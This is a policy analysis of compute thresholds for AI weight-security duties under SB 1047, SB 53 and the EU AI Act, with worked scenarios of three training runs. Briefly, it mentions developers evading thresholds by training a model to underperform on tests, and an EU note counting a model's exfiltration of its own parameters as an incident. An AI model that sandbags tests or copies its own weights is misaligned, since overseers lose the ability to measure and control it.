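OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch is a research organisation that estimates the training compute of notable models. If OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern, the main run for GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes.

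OpenAI needed less compute because of reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for the main training run as for everything after it. They then developed "reasoning" training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step. This improved models so much that a developer could cut the main run about tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch AI gives the example of a $200 million main run followed by $2 million of older-style training, which produces about the same result as a $20 million main run followed by $2 million of reasoning training. Epoch calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

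SB 1047 set a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it would have covered the first of these models and exempted the second, though a thief would value them about equally.

Heim and Koessler had expected any change in the relationship between compute and ability to be gradual. A tenfold saving within about a year is faster than that, which supports Hooker. It also weakens Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training that starts at 1% of the main run's compute would match it after eight months. California and the EU were therefore right to count later training too.

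According to Caputo (2025), when developers improved models mainly through larger main training runs, officials could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources that went into it. This advance warning becomes less dependable when progress comes from other sources.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to Epoch, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models probably used less than 6 × 10^25. If SB 53 had been in force then, its definition of a frontier model would have excluded most of the best closed models. The EU's threshold would probably have covered them.

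Epoch expected the trend to reverse, because reasoning training was becoming such a large share of the total that expanding it further would be expensive. It predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-6 Astra, but developers' budgets make it plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $171 million at August's rental price, less than 2% of that sum. Much of the money goes to serving customers and running experiments, but a company with such a budget can easily afford a training run above the American threshold.

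### Capable models below the thresholds

The best-known capable models below both thresholds are Chinese. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained the underlying model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. (This estimate counts only the parameters used for each token. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the chips never perform most of those operations.) Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

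Neither model needed legal protection from theft, because the developers published the weights. But another company could train a model of similar quality, keep the weights private, and have no duty under SB 53 to protect them. In the EU, the company would have a security duty only if the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

A large developer can get a similar result through distillation, training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* says a student could approach its teacher's ability with less than 10^25 FLOP, though the EU might still classify the student by its capabilities. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but does not settle whether the teacher's own training also counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute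 Accounting* (2025) recommends counting it.

SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it defines model weights as the parameters of a frontier model. A company could therefore be legally required to follow its security policy for the weights of a teacher model but not for those of a student model trained on the teacher's outputs, even if the student were nearly as dangerous.

Developers and users can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make models below a threshold as capable as those above it. The gains have limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. Counting this computation toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the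 model.

How much the extra computation adds to the risk from theft depends on the thief's computing resources. A criminal group with a few hundred rented chips could not run a large stolen model for hours on every problem, but a government with its own data centres could. A model that is dangerous only when run with heavy computation therefore mainly needs protection from states, the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. Its training compute may still be too low for any of the laws to require that protection.

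Newsom's argument about small, specialised models is most persuasive in biology, but a lower threshold there also has problems. Hooker notes that training xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, took about six times the 10^23 operations that Biden's order set as the threshold for biological models, without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. Galactica, a general scientific model with some of the same abilities, would probably have escaped the lower threshold because biological sequences were not its main training data. A developer could deliberately avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

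### The effect of better training methods

Apart from sudden changes such as reasoning training, methods improve every year, which reduces the compute needed for a given ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for language models this compute halves about every eight months, so it falls by a factor of nearly three each year. Their range was five to 14 months, or a factor of about five to 1.8 each year. Their data end in 2023, before reasoning training, so a faster rate, such as a factor of six each year, is also worth considering.

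The table starts with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to achieve today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

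After three years at the sixfold rate, a developer could train the model for $450,000 to $1.2 million at 2023 to 2026 chip rental prices. The model would then fall far below every compute threshold that currently triggers a security duty.

Heim and Koessler count better methods as a reason to lower thresholds over time. This reason is weaker for weight theft, because open-weight models improve too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In that time, the compute needed to match today's best closed model would fall by a factor of about 1.8 at the threefold rate, or 2.6 at the sixfold rate. After that, a thief could probably download an equivalent model instead of stealing one.

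A threshold at about a third of the compute behind the leading models would therefore cover most of the weights worth stealing, if developers are about equally efficient and the gap is similar for other dangerous abilities. Neither condition is certain. A company with a new method as powerful as reasoning training could produce weights worth stealing with compute well below the threshold, and the gap in biology may be longer.

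### Models that are hardly worth stealing

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 165 such models by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306), and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (range 45 to 148). The chairs who wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had drafted it for only 5 to 15 providers.

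These counts exaggerate the burden, since one company may train a dozen of the models. Much of the cost of security is fixed, so a company that has built restricted servers and vetted its staff for one model can protect the next at little extra cost. The number of companies would be a better measure of the burden.

The more serious problem is that many of the additional models will be worse than models anyone can download. Epoch AI expects the capabilities of leading models to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If a company trains an unremarkable closed model with 10^25 FLOP in 2028, a criminal or a foreign agency will be able to download better ones for free. The EU's code exempts such models, but the American laws do not.

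Some protection is still worthwhile. Hooker notes that larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so a stolen copy could reveal private information. A thief could also study the weights to find ways to manipulate the company's products. Both risks are reasons for ordinary commercial security, but not for defences against intelligence services.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds for light duties such as registration, because a company covered by mistake only has some extra paperwork. That is a fair defence of SB 53, which lets a company choose modest security and describe it. The same argument would not justify requiring SL3 for all 165 models.

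One solution is a threshold that moves with the leading models. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a fairly stable number of models. Hooker suggests a percentile of the models released each year, combined with several measures of performance. But the percentile can't be calculated until the year ends, and the size of the largest run is usually secret. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting confidential figures and publishing a threshold for the following year. The regulator would also have to watch what developers publish. If they stopped releasing strong open models, last year's closed models would still be worth stealing after the threshold had moved above them.

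### The Commission's review of the EU threshold

The AI Act requires the European Commission to update the Act's thresholds when necessary, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this power with SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment.

In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the code, also supported a revision. That October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended regular reviews in a study for the Commission's research centre. They also proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, because that date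 is clearer than the moment a developer "learns" that it will pass the threshold.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that included the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission does not appear to have announced a change by November.

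Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would spare companies with middling models, but by Epoch's figures it would also have excluded most of the leading closed models of 2023 to 2025. If reasoning training brings another similar reduction in training compute, the higher threshold could exclude leading models again. For weight security, the code's exemption for models less capable than one that is free to download is a better way to reduce the burden, because it still covers efficient models that are worth stealing.

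### Checking a developer's figure

Anyone can estimate the compute used to train a model if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. Austria's regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article. The formula gives the same result for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish these figures, and there are no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can check training compute mainly for models whose weights are already publicly available.

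A regulator could demand the number of parameters and tokens, estimate training compute from them, and compare the result with records of chip use. The cloud company can supply those records for rented chips, but the regulator would need data centre logs for chips the developer owns, perhaps with electricity bills as a rough check. At the speed in the Commission's example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, so the owner of such a cluster could not claim to lack the capacity to pass 10^26.

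However, having the capacity for a training run does not prove that the run took place. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or answering customers. A company could try to stay below a threshold by classifying part of its training as experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that developers could hide substantial work by counting only the final run and leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches.

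Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, finds that the last third made the model worse, returns to the copy saved before that third, and trains it with another 5 × 10^25. The company has performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but only 9 × 10^25 of them produced the final weights. SB 53 does not specify whether the abandoned operations count.

Spreading a training run over several sites would make it harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that SB 1047's customer checks at cloud companies had their own compute threshold. A developer could have stayed below that threshold at each company by dividing its training among several. Hooker doubts that anyone could trace the total compute if the hardware belonged to many participants.

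The Commission is best placed to investigate because it can demand information and evaluate models. According to Stan, it can evaluate them even before release. Unexpectedly strong test results would justify asking how a developer had stayed below 10^25 FLOP, but they would not prove that it had lied, since DeepSeek matched much larger models with a third of that compute. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would not check a company's claim to be below the thresholds, because only companies above them must hire an auditor.

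The exact amount of training compute matters only for models near the threshold. A developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing can hardly dispute that its flagship model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, whichever operations it counts.

### Cost, revenue, research spending and capability

| Trigger | Can the developer know it before training? | How a developer could stay outside the law |
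|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from its plan | Distil a larger model, or classify training as experiments |
| Cost of training | Yes, except for later price changes | Choose a low market price for computation |
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Pay for training with investors' money and sell little |
| Research spending | Yes, from its budget | Book research as product work, or spread it over separate companies |
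| Tested capability | No, it can only forecast | Test badly, or train the model to do poorly on the test |

A cost threshold has most of the weaknesses of a compute threshold, and chip prices add another source of error. Revenue is easy to verify, but it is only loosely related to what a company's models can do.

Research spending is a more promising criterion than training compute. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give developers another reason to train with less compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) later proposed that laws for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. One way to identify such developers is by their spending on AI research and development, and a company cannot get below a spending limit by changing how it trains one model.

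A spending test would have worked better for GPT-5 than a compute threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A law based on that spending would have covered OpenAI and its distilled models in both years. Such a law would also suit how companies organise security, since they usually protect all their models with the same staff, networks and buildings.

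A spending test could miss a dangerous model if an efficient small company trained it without spending enough to qualify. California's working group raised the same objection to thresholds based on the developer. A spending test would also cover trivial models at large companies, unless the law exempted models no better than free ones.

Tested capability comes closest to measuring what a thief would gain, but developers can test a model only after its weights exist. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend that developers reserve the most rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This would save money, but a developer could avoid those evaluations by doing the first, cheaper test carelessly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency define frontier models by their dangerous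 capabilities and keep the definition up to date. Protecting a model during training under such a definition would still require a forecast of its capabilities.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* discusses another measure proposed for the EU, the number of people a model reaches. Reach makes sense as a measure for harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users. It has little bearing on theft, because a thief can misuse a model that has never had a customer.

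Legislators could combine two of these triggers, both of which would apply before training. Research spending would determine which companies need secure facilities, and a threshold of around 10^25 FLOP would determine which of their closed models must be kept there. The rules could also cover any smaller company that planned a training run of that size. The authorities could later exempt models that tests showed to be harmless or no better than those anyone can download for free. The rules would be most likely to miss a model that a small company trained cheaply with a new method, and the authorities would probably learn of it only by testing it.

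## When each duty would begin: three training runs compared

The rules on weight security differ most in when their duties begin. The three hypothetical training runs below show when that would be under SB 1047 (as if Governor Newsom had signed it), the EU AI Act, SB 53 and a capability-based company policy.

### The assumptions

The policy is also invented, a composite of policies that large developers have written. The company gives every model ordinary security, about SL2 on RAND's scale, and moves to about SL3 on the day its tests show that a model could help people cause severe harm. It runs those tests after training and makes no promise to report thefts. All three models are dangerous by this standard.

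In each case, testing ends 20 days after training does. Staff then start using the model, and the company puts it on sale in America and the EU 30 days later. None of the companies has trained a model above a legal threshold before, so none has a security framework in force. SB 1047's original threshold of 10^26 operations still applies.

The runs take place after August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties for general-purpose models among those that already apply.

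### Run A: a large company and a very large model

A company with over $500 million in revenue last year trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at an even rate over 100 days. Total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP on day 4 and 10^26 FLOP on day 34. The company finishes testing on day 120 and starts selling the model on day 150. At 2023 to 2026 chip rental prices, the run costs about $290 million to $770 million.

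SB 1047 would have applied earliest. The company knows from its plan that the model will exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so it would have needed reasonable protections before day 1 of training.

Under the EU AI Act, the duty could begin on day 1 if it covers the model's whole lifecycle, on day 4 if it starts when the model meets the threshold, or on day 150 if it starts at release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports day 4, since it says that a provider must comply once its model meets the condition.

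The remaining possibility is day 120, when staff start to use the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments that the Act applies to AI that a company uses only in-house, unless the company developed it solely for scientific research. Pistillo's employer, the safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the research and development exemption as covering everything before internal use begins, including the main training run, though it says some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Run A's company could therefore have a security duty from day 120 if it used its model to run a service it already sells.

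Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. With a similar delay after day 120, Run A's model would be released around day 300. If the duty started only at release, the finished weights would have no protection under EU law for about 200 days. A company that never released the model might hope to avoid the duty, though Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* against assuming that in-house models are outside the Act.

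The argument about in-house use does not rule out the two earliest dates. Pistillo separates it from the question of what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act covers. On that question he cites Article 55 and the code of practice. Under the code, developers are expected to take measures during development as well as after a model goes on the market.

If the company has signed the code, its security commitment could start later than the Act's duty, because the code exempts models that are inferior to one anyone can download. Suppose Run A produces the best closed model of its time. If open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, as they do in cyber capabilities, matching the best open model would take between 1/2.6 and 1/1.8 of Run A's compute. The company would reach that amount between about day 39 and day 56. The model would probably overtake the open one after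 that, because at that point it would not yet have had its later training.

If the company estimates its compute on day 1, its framework under the code could be due as late as day 43, when training would be 43% complete.

SB 53 requires the company to have a published framework on day 1, because the company intends to take the run past 10^26 operations. Read literally, the act requires the framework to cover this model's weights only from day 34.

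The earlier date may make little difference to the level of security. If the company publishes its capability-based policy as its framework, it has promised roughly SL2 until the tests are complete and roughly SL3 afterwards. From day 1, the state could then penalise the company for falling below SL2, but it could not require SL3 before day 120.

### A theft on day 50 of Run A

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights halfway through the run, and nobody is hurt. The computation used to produce the stolen weights would cost about $256 million at August 2026 prices. A government with enough chips could finish the training itself.

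Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the company's defences were unreasonable, since the bill required developers to take account of attackers of this kind. The company would have had to report the theft within 72 hours, but only if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The company might have argued that the theft of a half-trained model did not increase that risk.

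The European Commission takes a stricter view of reporting. It says the serious incidents a provider must report include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of a model's parameters by a person or by the model itself, even if nobody is injured. However, the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply on day 50.

Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the theft. It would have broken the law only if it had failed to follow its own framework, and it may well have followed that framework fully, because SL2 is not meant to stop an intelligence service. The company would not have broken its voluntary policy, because no test had yet shown that the model was dangerous.

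### Run B: a start-up with an efficient method

A start-up with $100 million in revenue uses an efficient new method to train a highly capable model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP over 60 days. It keeps the weights private, finishes testing on day 80 and starts selling the model on day 110. The computation costs about $6 million to $15 million.

The model is at 60% of the EU threshold and 6% of the Californian ones, so no compute-based duty to secure its weights applies. With 20 times as much compute, the start-up would become a frontier developer under SB 53, but its revenue would still be too low for it to need a framework, so its security duties under that law would not change.

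The model was trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP, so in the EU it counts as a general-purpose model and the start-up has duties on documentation and copyright. The start-up has a security duty only if the model matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it. If the model matches them, the duty could begin as soon as it has those capabilities (by day 60) or at release on day 110. The start-up would not have to notify the Commission.

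Designation would make the duty clear but would come late. Suppose the scientific panel notices the model after its release, and the Commission informs the start-up of its decision on day 290, when the finished weights have existed for 230 days. According to the European Commission, the start-up could not ask for a reassessment for at least six months, and would need new reasons. The security duty would therefore continue until at least about day 470, even if a competitor overtook the model a month after designation.

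The start-up may also have counted its compute incorrectly. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, including any private data that the start-up later discarded. Suppose the 6 × 10^24 FLOP covers only training, and the training data came from a model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating a token with that model takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, so ten trillion tokens would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to exactly 10^25, and any more would exceed the threshold. If the start-up kept only one token in ten, it would reach 10^25 with a trillion tokens of usable data.

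However, the guidelines exclude the computation used to train the larger "parent" model in distillation. They also exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Two start-ups could therefore train equally dangerous models on similar data and end up on different sides of the threshold because one used a public data set and the other generated its own.

A company policy could protect the model much sooner than designation would. If the start-up had adopted the composite policy, it would have moved to SL3 on day 80, 210 days before the Commission's decision. But it doesn't have to adopt a policy or test for dangerous abilities. SL3 would also be expensive for a company that spent perhaps $10 million on training, and under the laws compared here, the company could postpone the work without penalty until the EU duty began.

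### Run C: a model that crosses the threshold in its second stage

Another company with over $500 million in revenue trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP over 80 days. It then adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning over 30 days, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The running total passes 10^25 on day 11 and 10^26 on day 101. The company finishes testing on day 130 and starts selling the model on day 160.

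The EU counts both stages, but the base model's compute alone is eight times the threshold. The duty could begin on day 1, day 11, day 130 or day 160, for the same reasons as in Run A. The European Commission also considers a model the same model throughout its development, so if the duty applies during training, it covers a copy of the base weights saved on day 80 as well as the finished weights.

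SB 1047 would have covered the model if the act counted reinforcement learning as part of training, because the total would then exceed 10^26 operations and cost about $107 million even at the lowest recent rental price. In that case, the company would have needed protections before day 1. If the act counted only the base run, the model would have stayed below the threshold.

The bill's separate rule for fine-tuning would not have applied to the second stage. The rule's threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, exactly the amount in that stage, but it applied only to models that were already covered. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights of a trained covered model", and the base model, at 8 × 10^25 operations, was not covered. Since reinforcement learning on an uncovered base model was not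 fine-tuning under the bill, it is hard to see what it could have been except training, which is a good argument for adding the stages together.

SB 53 expressly counts both stages, so when the duty begins depends on the company's plans. If the company intended from the start to add enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^26, it needed a framework on day 1. If it decided this only after seeing the base model, it needed one from about day 81, and SB 53 did not protect the base weights for 80 days. On the literal reading, the framework did not have to cover any weights from this run until day 101.

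A company might try to bring the total down to the threshold by excluding some computation. The EU guidelines let developers leave out computation for testing a model and for training the separate models that score its answers. SB 53 lists no such exclusions. If a third of the reinforcement learning compute went on these activities and the company excluded it, the total would be exactly 10^26 operations, and SB 53 covers only models above that. The EU also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, whereas SB 53 sets no margin. A company that honestly estimated 9.5 × 10^25 operations but used 1.1 × 10^26 would still have a frontier model under SB 53.

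The copy of the base weights saved on day 80 may remain outside SB 53 even after the finished model crosses the threshold. The act covers only the weights of frontier models, and this copy took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold. A thief who took it could add the reinforcement learning for about $29 million to $77 million in computing costs and avoid nearly three quarters of the cost of the whole run. A court might still treat the saved copy as part of the frontier model. The EU's approach avoids the problem. According to AGORA's copy of the act, SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

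Under the company's own policy, the base weights had only SL2 protection throughout. Testing the base model on day 80 might not have changed this, because the model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

### The results

The table assumes that the start-up in Run B has adopted the composite policy. In the EU, "adequate" security for a company that has signed the code means whatever is needed to stop the attackers named in its own Security Goal.

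| Run | Rule | Trigger met? | First day of the duty | Security owed | Must the company report a theft that injures nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SB 1047 | Yes | Before day 1 | Reasonable protections, probably above SL3 for a dangerous model | If it demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm |
| A | EU AI Act | Yes | Day 1, 4, 120 or 150, depending on the reading | Adequate | Yes, once the Act applies |
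| A | SB 53 | Yes | Day 1, or day 34 on the literal reading | What the company's framework promises | No |
| A | Company policy | Yes, by test results | Day 120 | About SL3 | No |
| B | SB 1047 | No | None | None | No |
| B | EU AI Act | Not by compute | By day 60 or on day 110 if it matches the most advanced models; day 290 by designation | Adequate | Yes, once the duty applies |
| B | SB 53 | No | None | None | No |
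| B | Company policy | Yes, by test results | Day 80 | About SL3 | No |
| C | SB 1047 | Only if reinforcement learning counts as training | Before day 1, or never | Reasonable protections, probably above SL3 for a dangerous model | If covered, and if it demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm |
| C | EU AI Act | Yes | Day 1, 11, 130 or 160, depending on the reading | Adequate | Yes, once the Act applies |
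| C | SB 53 | Yes | Day 1 if planned, about day 81 if decided later, day 101 on the literal reading | What the company's framework promises | No |
| C | Company policy | Yes, by test results | Day 130 | About SL3 | No |

### Law and company practice

Legal duties begin furthest ahead of company practice when a large model is still in training. In Run A, SB 1047 would have required strong defences about four months before the composite policy did, and the EU duty begins nearly as early if it applies during training. This gap depends on companies waiting for test results before they strengthen security. A company that already maintains a level like Anthropic's ASL-3 has roughly SL3 in place on day 1, ahead of anything the EU's code clearly requires.

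Four months is also too short to build an isolated data centre. Even under SB 1047, the earliest of the rules, a company would have had only as much notice as its own plans provided.

In Run B, the start-up is designated seven months after its own policy takes effect. The law can also come later than company practice for the large companies. If the EU duty starts only at release, it begins 30 days after they have moved to SL3 under their own policies. In these cases, the companies would already have promised the protections, and the law would add enforcement and a duty to report thefts.

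In Runs A and C, SB 53 can require a framework on the first day of training, but a company could promise only SL1 in that framework and still comply. The EU duty has a similar but milder weakness, because a signatory of the code chooses its own Security Goal but has to justify it to the AI Office. Of the laws now in force, therefore, only the AI Act could require Run A's company to protect its weights better during those 100 days than it had promised, and only if the Act applies before release.
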